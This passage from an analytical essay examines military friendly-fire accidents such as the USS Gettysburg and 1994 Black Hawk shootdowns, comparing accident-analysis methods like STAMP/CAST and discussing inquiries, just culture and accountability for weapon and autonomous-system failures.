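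The requirement to show the source of every identity label also gets "partly addressed". If the label "cruise missile" rested only on the track's course and the lack of an IFF reply, the display would have had to say so. But the captain would still have taken the missing reply seriously if he thought the equipment was working. The requirement needs an addition:

> If a label depends on the absence of a signal, the display shall show whether the equipment that should have received the signal is working, and when it last received a valid reply from any aircraft.

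It is unclear whether the requirement for notice of a changed track identifier would have helped here. The jets appeared as "unknown", but the published accounts don't establish whether the ship had earlier tracked them as friendly under different numbers. If it had, linking the old tracks to the new ones might have saved the aircraft.

| Requirement | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trend display | Irrelevant | A descending jet looked like the threat the crew expected |
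| Notice of changed identifier | Open | The public accounts don't establish whether the jets' track numbers changed |
| Owner for known defects | Partly addressed | Crews would have been told, but the deadlines are too slow |
| Source of target data | Partly addressed | It would not have shown that the IFF equipment was failing |
| Event recorder | Open | The public accounts don't establish what the ship recorded internally |
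| Design records, authority to stop fielding, supplier liability | Open | The public accounts say almost nothing about design decisions |

None of these requirements scores "harmful", but a cruder one based on the Patriot accidents, such as forbidding any ship or battery to fire while its IFF is faulty, would have. On the Gettysburg, this rule might have saved the jets, but it would also have repeatedly barred the strike group's air-defence ship from firing during a week of missile and drone attacks. A reviewer who scored only the wrongful shots would miss this harm, so the test has to include the justified shots from the same night.

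The scores also depend on which document the reviewer reads. The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), blames too little training together, too little "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up) and poor cohesion, and mentions no equipment fault in the shootdown. Anyone scoring from this summary alone would mark nearly every requirement irrelevant. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, yet lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem also affected other types of ship, and another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The spending is good evidence that the Navy took the faults seriously, but not that they caused this shootdown.

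### What the requirements missed

A test should also check whether each of the accident's contributing factors has a matching requirement. Several factors on the Gettysburg have none.

When a Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles, the clearest problem was the failure to stop firing. Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The War Zone says that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. These accounts are compatible if the calls came from people without command authority, such as the pilots. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The shots were about 40 seconds apart, so stopping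 the second by voice would have been very hard. A requirement might instead give every unit a single control that sounds a cease-fire alarm at the firing console within a set time. Testers would have to check how often crews set it off by mistake during real attacks.

Other gaps are outside the weapon. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and its crew did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. Engineers can show the return plan on the ship's displays, but they can't give the crew the practice it lacked. If poor training explains most of an accident, a set of engineering requirements should get a low score, and adding requirements until the score improves would hide the training problem.

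Accountability is the hardest part to test from outside. Most outlets quote the investigation as finding the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Marine Corps Times reports that Captain Justin Hodges was relieved in January 2025, but The Washington Times (2025) says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the report doesn't show whether the Navy removed him for cause. The Navy did not disclose any punishments, and a senior officer told reporters that he felt no obligation to publish them "to the world". Someone evidently explained the shootdown to the investigators, but the public record doesn't establish whether anyone bore consequences for it.

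### When a case is not ready

On 2 March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command first attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The press, citing unnamed sources, then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot the jets down. The two accounts may be compatible, since "air defences" can include fighters as well as missile batteries.

A reviewer can't score requirements on that basis. If a ground battery fired, the reviewer needs to know what mode it was in, how its software classified the tracks and what its crew could see. If a fighter pilot fired, they need to know what the pilot saw, what a controller told him and whether he had selected each aircraft. The notice of a changed identifier might be vital in one version and irrelevant in the other, so picking the version that suits the requirements would make the test worthless.

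A case is ready for use if it has a published investigation that establishes which weapon fired and who or what selected the target, and a timeline detailed enough to show what the operators knew before firing. The Gettysburg case meets this standard for some requirements but not others, so half the rows in its table are open. The Kuwait case, on those two accounts, doesn't meet it for any. The standard also excludes accidents that commentators attribute to an automated targeting system without a supporting investigation.

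### What a score can show

One good score proves little about how often a requirement would help. Suppose reviewers draw test accidents at random from all the accidents they care about, and a requirement scores "addressed" on every one. After one success, they can be 95% confident only that it addresses at least 5% of such accidents. After three, the figure is 37%, and after ten it is 74%. Real tests would support less confidence, because reviewers choose accidents that have published reports instead of drawing them at random. The Gettysburg also belongs to the same navy as the Vincennes and uses the same combat system, Aegis, although its version is far newer, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

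A partial success can still provide evidence about a mechanism. In 2003 the Army had not taught Patriot crews about the system's known tendency to misclassify aircraft. In 2024 a different service with a different weapon sent a crew on watch without knowing that its IFF was failing. Such failures are therefore harder to dismiss as peculiar to the Patriot.

A score of "irrelevant" means only that this accident happened in another way. The trend display, for example, is still a simple way to address the kind of mistake made on the Vincennes. A score of "harmful" is more serious, even if it occurs only once, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a requirement can block a justified shot. The reviewer should then rewrite the requirement or limit where it applies.

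Since the scorers know how each accident ended, they will tend to see chances to prevent it. One check is to mix in decoys, plausible requirements unrelated to the earlier accidents, without telling the scorers which are which. Suppose they find that four of six real requirements would have helped at least partly, and so would three of six decoys. The scorers are probably being generous, because the real requirements did hardly better than the decoys. If none of the decoys would have helped, the result deserves more trust, though six of each is still a small sample.

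Any changes that the reviewer makes after the test need to be tested on another accident, preferably one involving a different navy or a weapon on land. The warning about failed IFF equipment, the automatic start of the defect clock and the cease-fire alarm would all score very well against the Gettysburg accident, because they were written to fit it.

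## Systems analysis of a single accident

Some researchers analyse a single accident in more depth than is possible when comparing six or seven. Several have chosen the 1994 case in which US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The records of this accident are unusually full. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), which reviewed the investigations for Congress, the Air Force's accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses and filled 25 volumes with evidence.

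### Accidents as inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Most investigators explain an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson objects that the starting point of such a chain is arbitrary, and that investigators looking for someone to blame often stop when they find a suitable person. In STAMP, an accident happens because people and equipment did not enforce a safety constraint, a condition that must hold for the system to be safe. For example, fighters must not fire at friendly aircraft.

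A controller is any person or machine that enforces a constraint, such as a pilot, a general or a computer. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to act, feedback, and a model of the process it controls. For example, a general who wants to prevent friendly fire has to give orders, hear what pilots are doing, and have a correct idea of who is flying where. Accidents most often happen when the controller's model is wrong, which is possible even if all the equipment works.

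CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) applies this model to an accident, while STPA applies it to a system before use. McCarthy gives nine steps for CAST, which fall into five stages. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, does not follow his list, but its STAMP analysis of the Black Hawk shootdown covers most of the steps.

### Stage one: losses, hazards and constraints

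The analyst first identifies the loss and the hazard, then the constraints that should have controlled the hazard. Here the loss was 26 lives, and the hazard was that someone would mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and shoot at it. The F-15 pilots had to know who was in the no-fly zone and follow the rules of engagement. Their commanders had to make Army and Air Force procedures consistent and check that people followed them.

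An analyst who knows how an accident ended can easily write constraints that nobody could have met. For example, Leveson and colleagues require the pilots to identify every other aircraft in the zone "at all times", which was hardly possible. It is fairer to take constraints from documents that predate the accident. The operation's Airspace Control Order, which all crews had to read, required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element. This officer flew aboard the AWACS, the radar aircraft that controlled traffic, and had the authority to stop an engagement.

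### Stage two: the control structure and the events

The analyst then draws a diagram of who controlled whom. Here it runs from the Joint Chiefs of Staff through the US commander in Europe to the commander of the task force. Below him, an Army headquarters ran the helicopters and an Air Force headquarters ran the fighters. The Air Force headquarters also had tactical control of the helicopters inside the zone, but the Army planned their missions. Aboard the AWACS, the en route controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and the zone controller handled aircraft inside it.

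The analyst sets out the events only after this. The Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the F-15s, under an exception to the rule that fighters had to sweep it first. Their crews reported to the en route controller, landed at the town of Zakhu, and later told him they were leaving for Irbil, deep inside the zone. As the F-15s arrived, the helicopters disappeared from radar among the mountains.

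The lead F-15 pilot then detected a low, slow aircraft. The AWACS controllers first told him they had no contact there, then that they did, but never mentioned friendly helicopters. His IFF queries got no lasting reply. He flew past, identified two helicopters as Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The lead pilot took the wingman's answer, "tally two", as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot shot down one of the helicopters.

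### Stage three: equipment, people and beliefs

The analysis of causes starts with the equipment. Every radio worked, but the F-15 and Black Hawk crews could not have spoken to each other. The F-15s had new anti-jamming radios, which the Black Hawks lacked. The Airspace Control Order required F-15 pilots to switch to ordinary mode for several kinds of aircraft with older radios, but it did not list Black Hawks. The helicopters had also stayed on the en route frequency. The task force commander said this had been presented to him as a safety measure because of their radios.

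The IFF failure is harder to explain. The Black Hawks were sending the general (Mode I) code meant for use outside the zone, and the accident board's president concluded that this was why the F-15s got no Mode I reply. But a later Air Force analysis found that at the settings the lead pilot described for some queries, his display should have shown any Mode I reply, whatever the code, and GAO agreed. The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies at the same time. Nobody could explain why the encrypted signal, Mode IV, had also failed. Leveson and colleagues mistakenly report that the Air Force's finding was about Mode IV, so a reviewer who relied on their paper would investigate the wrong signal.

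The analyst then works upwards through the control structure and asks what each controller did and believed, and why. The table gives some answers from Leveson and colleagues and from GAO.

| Controller | What he did | What he believed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | Fired after one visual pass of three to four seconds | The helicopters were Iraqi | He had heard that no friendly helicopters were there, and his training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground without the extra fuel tanks these carried |
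| En route controller | Did not warn the fighters | The helicopters were near the edge of the zone | They usually stayed there, and he did not know which town their code word for the destination meant |
| Senior director of the AWACS controllers | Defended removing the helicopter symbol from the screens | The helicopters had landed | Their signals had faded |
| Airborne Command Element | Did not stop the engagement | The pilots would ask him before firing | The rules required it |
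| Task force commander | Did not check whether F-15 pilots received helicopter schedules | Every squadron received them | He flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had obtained them on his own initiative |

The senior director said the crew did not want to show a helicopter in the wrong place to commanders on the ground, who received the AWACS's picture. The computer kept moving the track at its last known speed and direction, but without the H that marked it as a helicopter. In trying to avoid showing a false position, the crew lost the only visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

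Analysts using CAST also check whether anyone was responsible for each constraint. Nobody had written procedures for how AWACS crews should handle helicopters inside the zone, so an inquiry should ask the commanders why. The pilots had a written duty to report an unidentified aircraft, and the inquiry can ask them why they did not do so. These checks are useful for accountability, even though CAST is intended to avoid blame.

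### Stage four: flaws in the whole structure

Some problems appear only when the analyst looks at several controllers together. The AWACS surveillance crew thought they were responsible for tracks south of the 36th parallel, outside the zone. The other controllers thought surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the other controllers' view, but each group could still leave an unknown aircraft in the zone to the other. After the operation's mission changed in 1991, the task force also abolished the post that coordinated the Army and Air Force headquarters and did not replace it.

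The analyst also asks how the structure changed over time. AWACS crews normally left helicopters with the en route controller, probably because the helicopters' visits to the edge of the zone were too short to justify handing them over twice. This practice worked until the Black Hawks flew deeper into the zone.

Scott Snook, in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), calls this practical drift. People adapt written procedures to make their own work easier, and each adaptation seems safe until a situation arises in which the groups depend on each other to follow the original rules. Leveson and colleagues describe much the same process but dispute Snook's claim that the handover was missing because a broken computer terminal hindered communication between the two controllers. They reply that en route controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. This is a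 good objection about the handover, but the zone controller might still have heard about the helicopters if he had been in his usual seat.

Drift explains the controllers' behaviour better than the pilots'. About a week before the shootdown, an Airborne Command Element ordered F-15 pilots to break off an intercept, and they initially ignored him. The director of operations then told the F-15s' representative at a meeting that the officer's word was final. GAO could not establish that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, attended, but officials said fighter crews knew about the incident. When people have gradually forgotten an old rule, practice needs to be compared regularly with procedure, but if commanders restated the rule a week before the accident, the reviewer has to ask why that was not enough.

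### Stage five: recommendations

Within 24 hours, commanders had added helicopter flight times to the daily flight orders, changed the rules of engagement and defined the AWACS crew's duties more fully. The Black Hawks later got new radios. These changes made sense for that operation, but a builder needs a requirement that applies to other systems, such as:

> If a track that an operator has identified as friendly fades, the display shall keep its identity and show the time of last contact until an operator records that the aircraft has landed or left. If anyone designates a target where the faded aircraft could now be, the system shall warn that person and the controller.

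Testers could fly aircraft behind mountains, or simulate this, and count the missed and false warnings. After ten minutes, a helicopter flying at 120 knots could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of its last known position, so an enemy aircraft in that area would also trigger the warning. The warning should therefore prompt a check, not block the shot. It would reach a fighter pilot only if his aircraft shared data with the controller's display, so the requirement has to cover that link too.

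The main advantage of a deep analysis is that the requirement addresses a specific mechanism, and the reviewer can explain how compliance might have changed what each person knew. The analysis can't show how often displays elsewhere lose the identity of friendly aircraft.

### The figure of 130 errors

In Technology and Society, Cummings attributes a count of 130 causal human errors to one government investigation. The count probably comes from a looser statement. Leveson and colleagues cite GAO's report for an Air Combat Command official's remark that investigators had identified "over 130 different mistakes" as being involved. The official was summarising several investigations, and a mistake can be involved in an accident without causing it. GAO was reviewing those investigations, and Congress had asked it not to reinvestigate the shootdown. A reviewer should therefore attribute the figure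 to the official and drop the word "causal".

Other investigators reached very different counts. An Air Force task force of more than 120 people named two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew did not give the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots misidentified the target. A separate team made about 140 recommendations. These counts are compatible because they depend on what investigators include and how finely they divide it.

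An example from Leveson shows how easily the number of recorded errors can change. In 1995 an airline pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed R into the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer, R referred to a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the pilot's entry, including failure to check, poor training, and a chart that used a different code from the computer's, so an investigator could record one error or seven.

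A list of errors also omits sensible actions that contributed to an accident. The F-16 squadron leader did well to obtain the helicopter schedules, but his success misled the task force commander about what other squadrons received, which helps to explain why the commander saw no problem. Masys (2010), in *Fratricide in Air Operations*, similarly argues that pilot error needs explaining and is not itself an explanation.

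### AcciMap, HFACS and EAST

Three other methods organise the same facts differently. AcciMap, which the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen developed, is a diagram that arranges causes in levels, from government and management down to physical events, with lines linking related causes. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts factors into standard categories, grouped under unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) combines several methods to show who did what, who spoke to whom and who knew what.

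Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, applied these three methods and STAMP to the Black Hawk shootdown and judged them on eleven criteria. They concluded that EAST appeared to perform best. This is weak evidence for choosing EAST in general, because they studied only one accident and Stanton had helped develop the method. They also left open which methods could help predict accidents as well as explain them.

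AcciMap would add a one-page diagram of how decisions at headquarters affected the cockpit. But a line from "no helicopter procedures" to "no handover" would not by itself show what the controller believed, which a designer needs to know.

HFACS makes accidents easier to compare because its categories stay the same. Safety investigators at the US Department of Defense have used it since 2011 (Sluss, *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*), so a reviewer may find that they have already coded a case. But the categories can hide important differences. The AWACS crew had one simulator session together instead of two, and the F-15 pilots had studied the wrong photographs of Black Hawks. An analyst could code both problems as inadequate training, though they need different remedies.

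EAST gives the most detailed account of how the pilots formed their belief. In *Fratricide*, Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009) found that the pilots knew Black Hawks might fly that day, but a series of cues persuaded them that no friendly aircraft were in the zone at that moment. These included the daily schedule, the briefing, the AWACS reports, the missing IFF replies and the visual pass.

Some of these cues were probably not independent, since both the schedule and the briefing lacked the helicopters' flight times. If each of five cues is three times as likely when an aircraft is hostile as when it is friendly, five independent cues multiply the odds that it is hostile by 3⁵, or 243, but five cues that all result from the same missing information multiply the odds by only 3. This strengthens the case for requiring every identity label to show its source.

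The numerical results from EAST are less useful. Rafferty and colleagues counted 41 communications, classed 61% of tasks as teamwork and scored coordination at about 1.9 out of 3. They suggest that low coordination may have contributed to the accident, but the score means little without scores from similar flights that ended safely.

### Hindsight, blame and agreement between analysts

CAST is meant to limit hindsight bias by requiring the analyst to record what information each person had and lacked, the context, and the reasons for each decision. It also discourages the analyst from ending the analysis at the last person to act. Stringfellow (2010), in *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, says that safety engineers often want blame-free reports but struggle with methods that seem to make individuals look culpable.

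The procedure can't guarantee a fair judgement. Leveson and colleagues write that the lead pilot did not perform "a proper visual identification", which is easier to conclude once you know what the helicopters were. The accident board tested what he could have seen by filming an F-15 as it approached a Black Hawk from different heights and distances. A better test would mix such films with films of Hinds and show them to pilots who haven't been told which helicopter they are seeing.

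The people in the table may also have misreported their beliefs. Leveson and colleagues note that the F-15 pilots gave a different explanation a week later, when they faced possible charges of negligent homicide. On the day of the accident, the lead pilot said his first Mode IV query had succeeded, but he later told the board the reply had lasted only a second. A CAST table should give the date and source of each belief, and leave the entry open if the accounts conflict.

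Different analysts may also disagree. The published studies of the Black Hawk shootdown don't show how much, because they used different methods and Rafferty and colleagues drew partly on Leveson's account. *Decoding an In-Flight Refueling Incident* (Fowler, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) applied both CAST and AcciMap to a US Marine Corps accident, but one team did both analyses, so the paper can't show whether two teams using CAST would agree. A reviewer looking for that evidence could start with the studies collected in *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review that covers both methods.

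Measuring agreement within the review is safer. Suppose two analysts apply CAST separately to the same records. One lists 30 flaws and the other 25, and 15 appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 different flaws, 38% of which appear on both lists. The first analyst found 15 of the second's 25, or 60%. If every flaw were equally easy to find and the analysts worked independently, the first would have found about 60% of all the flaws, which puts the total at 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 and leaves about ten still missing. The true total is probably higher, because both analysts are likely to notice the obvious flaws.

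### Combining CAST with a comparison

A vague comparison can make very different accidents look alike. Within days of the USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy jet in December 2024, Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compared it with the Black Hawk case and attributed both to organisational dynamics, human error and technological complexity. This explanation is probably true, but it is too general for a builder to test.

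Reviewers can do better by running CAST on each accident before comparing them. Ideally, a different analyst takes each case, so that the first analysis doesn't become a template for the rest. The analysts would also ideally finish their lists of flaws before seeing each other's. For each flaw, the analyst should record what a controller believed, what was true and why the controller did not learn the truth. Reviewers can then match the flaws across cases. McCarthy has already applied CAST to the 2003 Tornado shootdown, which gives reviewers a second case.

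The table below uses established facts about three shootdowns to show what such a comparison might look like. It does not replace a full analysis of each.

| Question | Black Hawks, 1994 | Tornado, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the shooters know about friendly aircraft? | They believed there were no friendly helicopters in the zone | They lacked a wide picture of the airspace | They believed all friendly aircraft had landed |
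| Why? | The F-15 pilots did not receive the flight plans, and the AWACS did not warn them | Communications equipment had not arrived | The crew did not understand the return plan |
| Why was there no valid IFF reply? | Unexplained | Fault in the aircraft | Probably the ship's faulty IFF |
| What happened to the aircraft's identity on the display? | The helicopter symbol disappeared | The system labelled the aircraft a missile | The jets appeared as unknown |

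In all three cases, the shooters lacked an accurate picture of friendly aircraft, but for different reasons. Putting flight plans on the weapon's display might have helped the F-15 pilots and the Gettysburg's crew. It would have done little for the Patriot crew if the plans had to arrive through equipment they did not have. A reviewer who compared only brief summaries could easily miss these differences and write one requirement for all three.

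The missing IFF replies are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem. A crew that receives a valid friendly reply will usually hold fire, so almost any set of friendly shootdowns will include missing replies. To find out how dangerous it is to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, the reviewer also needs cases in which a friendly aircraft did not reply and the crew held fire.

CAST can create false patterns too. It defines accidents as inadequate control, so analysts will always find inadequate control somewhere. If five analysts all report "poor coordination", their agreement may reflect the method more than the accidents. The reviewer should count a match only if the same kind of information failed to reach the same kind of controller for a similar reason.

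A review that must produce engineering requirements also has to include the weapon's developers in the control structure. The structure that Leveson and colleagues describe runs from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the aircraft and leaves out the companies that designed the radios and displays. In *Machine Failing*, Ding starts instead with contractors and procurement officials. A reviewer who adds them to the CAST diagram can examine the designer of the AWACS display in the same way as its users, asking what he believed crews would do when a helicopter's signal faded and whether any of them had told him what they really did.

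## Safety boards, command inquiries and courts

Most of what a reviewer knows about a weapon accident comes from statements that officials took afterwards, and witnesses choose their words according to how those officials can use the statements. A radar operator may admit to a safety board that he had stopped trusting an alarm, but he has good reason to say less to an officer who can recommend a reprimand. A reviewer therefore needs to know what kind of inquiry produced each document in the case file.

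### How the inquiries differ

Civil aviation separates learning from blame most clearly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in an annex to its founding convention. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) gives the two central rules. An investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, and each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation authorities and of anyone else who could interfere.

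The list of amendments in ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) shows that this separation developed gradually. ICAO gave some investigation records privileged status in 1976. In 1994 it told states to keep proceedings about blame separate from investigations, and in 2010 it added rules for monitoring what states do about safety recommendations. A state's designated authority can still release a protected record if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. ICAO convened a group of experts in 2014 to help revise the rules on protecting records.

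These rules can apply to weapon accidents when the weapon hits a civil aircraft. The country where the accident happened has to open the inquiry, so Iran led the investigation after its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020. Even an investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulator may have no power to question its country's missile crews.

The US armed forces often investigate a serious aircraft accident twice. A safety board looks for ways to prevent another one. It can promise confidentiality to witnesses, including a contractor's engineers, and the service withholds their statements and the board's conclusions from the public and from disciplinary proceedings. A second board, which the Air Force calls an accident investigation board, writes a public report and collects evidence for lawsuits and discipline. It receives factual material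 from the safety board, such as recorder data, but has to interview the witnesses again.

A US command investigation is less independent, because a commander appoints the investigating officer and decides what to do with the findings. Army Regulation 15-6 sets the Army's rules for these investigations. In Britain, under regulations made in 2008, a service inquiry panel investigates and reports on the facts set out in its terms of reference. The Defence Safety Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence, convenes panels for the most serious safety accidents and normally tells them not to attribute blame.

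| | Civil aviation | US safety board | US accident board | US command investigation | UK service inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevention | Prevention | Public explanation, lawsuits, discipline | Facts for the commander | Facts and, usually, prevention |
| Who runs it | A state authority | The armed service | The armed service | An officer the commander appoints | A panel within the defence ministry |
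| Access to military evidence | Depends on the armed forces | Wide | Wide, except confidential statements | Wide | Wide |
| Use of statements against witnesses | Only if an authority allows disclosure | No, if the board promised confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Some protection, set by regulations |
| Publication | Final report normally public | Conclusions withheld | Public report | Often redacted or withheld | Often public, with redactions |
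| Who decides on changes | Those who receive the recommendations | Service leaders | Service leaders | The commander and his superiors | The defence ministry |

None of these investigators can order a manufacturer to redesign a weapon. According to *Recommendations*, investigators in aviation, shipping and nuclear power report to a statutory body, which must accept each recommendation or explain why it refuses. The US Army requires its investigators to address each recommendation to the level of command best able to carry it out. If a recommendation has no addressee, organisations can pass it back and forth indefinitely.

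Armed forces revise these rules often, so a reviewer should look up the version in force at the time of the accident.

### Candour and accountability

Witnesses speak more freely when nobody can use their words against them, but accountability requires someone to answer for their decisions. Suppose a display engineer tells a safety board in confidence that he warned of a confusing symbol and his manager overruled him. The board can get the symbol changed, but nobody outside it can ask the manager why he overruled the engineer. Without the promise of confidentiality, the engineer might have kept quiet, leaving the symbol unchanged.

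In the Black Hawk case, the F-15 pilots changed their explanation after a week, when they faced possible criminal charges. Fear of prosecution is a plausible reason, though memories also change within a week.

Confidentiality can also protect manufacturers from questions or stop them from defending themselves. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), an injured pilot had sued companies responsible for his ejection equipment, and the companies wanted the confidential statements that witnesses had given to Air Force safety investigators. The Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold the statements.

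Written records ease this conflict. A promise of confidentiality covers what the engineer tells the board, but not the memo he wrote five years earlier. If developers have to record design decisions and objections when they make them, an inquiry can establish who decided what without using anyone's protected testimony. Witnesses can then concentrate on what no document contains, such as what an operator thought the symbol meant.

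### Just culture and its critics

Many airlines and hospitals try to settle the conflict with a "just culture", an idea that the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. It protects staff who report honest mistakes from punishment, but not those who are reckless or deliberately cause harm. In a common version, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk.

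To tell these apart, managers often use a substitution test, asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If most trained crews would have disabled the touch screen as the USS McCain's sailors did, punishing one sailor would be unfair and would not solve the problem. The inquiry should instead ask why the Navy accepted a design that crews had to work around.

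Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and one of the best-known critics of this approach, argues that there is no fixed line between honest error and recklessness. The person who draws it is usually a manager or prosecutor who knows how the event ended, and hindsight can make a tolerated habit look reckless. Dekker prefers to ask who was hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it.

His objection is strong for weapon accidents, because the organisation drawing the line may also have bought the weapon and written the training. But asking only about needs would leave an inquiry with little to say about an officer who had knowingly concealed a defect. A reviewer can still use the substitution test by putting it to people who have not been told the outcome. The test should also apply to designers and procurement officials, whose choices may look just as ordinary to their peers.

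### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator a "moral crumple zone" when he absorbs the blame for an accident although he shared control with a machine and could do little about its behaviour. Blaming him protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In a chapter on human-AI teams in war, written in 2023 or later, Devitt, of the University of Queensland, expects the same in armed forces that use AI for targeting. She argues that society is likely to punish operators, while the people who create and maintain the systems face little accountability.

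The best-known civilian example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at about 40 miles per hour when it hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to Devitt, the software identified a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the impact, reclassified it as "other" at 1.5 seconds and sounded an alert at 0.2 seconds. By then the car was less than four metres away. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before, so Vasquez had nobody to help her watch the road or keep her alert.

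The National Transportation Safety Board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The plea meant there was no trial to examine how responsibility should be divided between her and Uber.

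The case partly supports Elish's argument. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges, although decisions by Uber's managers had left her alone to monitor a car that seldom needed her. But a driver watching the road would probably have had time to react. An operator with only a 0.2-second warning and no other way to see the danger would be a much clearer example of what Elish describes.

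Military accidents don't always follow this pattern. The McCain case fits it well, since the ship's captain pleaded guilty to negligence while nobody who developed the steering software was held accountable. But hardly anyone took the blame for the Vincennes shootdown. Investigators did not name the developer of Aegis, and the only officer to receive a censure soon had it withdrawn.

Engineers can create a moral crumple zone by requiring an operator to approve every shot without giving them the means to judge each one. A requirement for operator approval should therefore specify how much time the operator gets, what evidence they see and how they can refuse. If the weapon cannot provide these, the person who authorised its use in that setting should answer for the shot.

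### Courts and administrative accountability

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains why courts often can't deal with accidents of this kind. A war crime usually requires intent or recklessness. Commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but normally only if the subordinate had criminal intent, which a machine can't have. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, has proposed that states should instead pay for "war torts", serious violations that their autonomous weapons cause without anyone intending them. Dickinson replies that few international courts could hear such claims, and that immunity rules may block them in national courts.

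She therefore argues for administrative accountability, which covers inquiries, penalties short of prosecution, and reforms within government. Her main example is the US airstrike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, which killed 42 people. The aircraft had taken off before its crew received the list of protected sites, and its video link failed. Senior officers had both the list and the target's coordinates but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

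The investigators concluded that some personnel had violated the law of war but had not committed war crimes. Sixteen people, including a general, received penalties ranging from removal from command to retraining. The defense secretary also ordered reviews of training, rules of engagement and command systems, which a criminal court could not easily have done.

Dickinson borrows six questions from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw that are useful for checking any such process: who must answer, to whom, for what, through what procedure, by what standard, and with what consequences. The Kunduz process was weakest on the second question, "to whom". Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, criticised the closed investigation and recommended a court of inquiry, which could have heard much of the evidence in public.

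She also writes that an inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 found that a fighter pilot had rushed his decision to bomb, and recommended no discipline. Neither shootdown involved a decision to bomb, so the finding probably concerns a different accident. A reviewer shouldn't cite it as evidence that investigators cleared the Patriot crews.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that accountability mechanisms can work given the incentives within the military. He is responding to a proposal that people should accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does, but his objection also applies to Dickinson's proposal. He cites a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defense secretary agreed. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's criticism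 that commanders decide whether cases go to trial, even though an investigation may expose their own mistakes.

The lack of punishment after Kabul does not by itself show that the system failed, and inferring from the deaths alone that someone deserved punishment would be outcome bias. Commanders do sometimes act, as they did after Kunduz, where sixteen people were penalised. Two prominent cases can't establish how often this happens, but the conflict of interest exists regardless. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on eleven interviews with Dutch military stakeholders, also found that autonomous weapons weaken accountability in reviews after their use.

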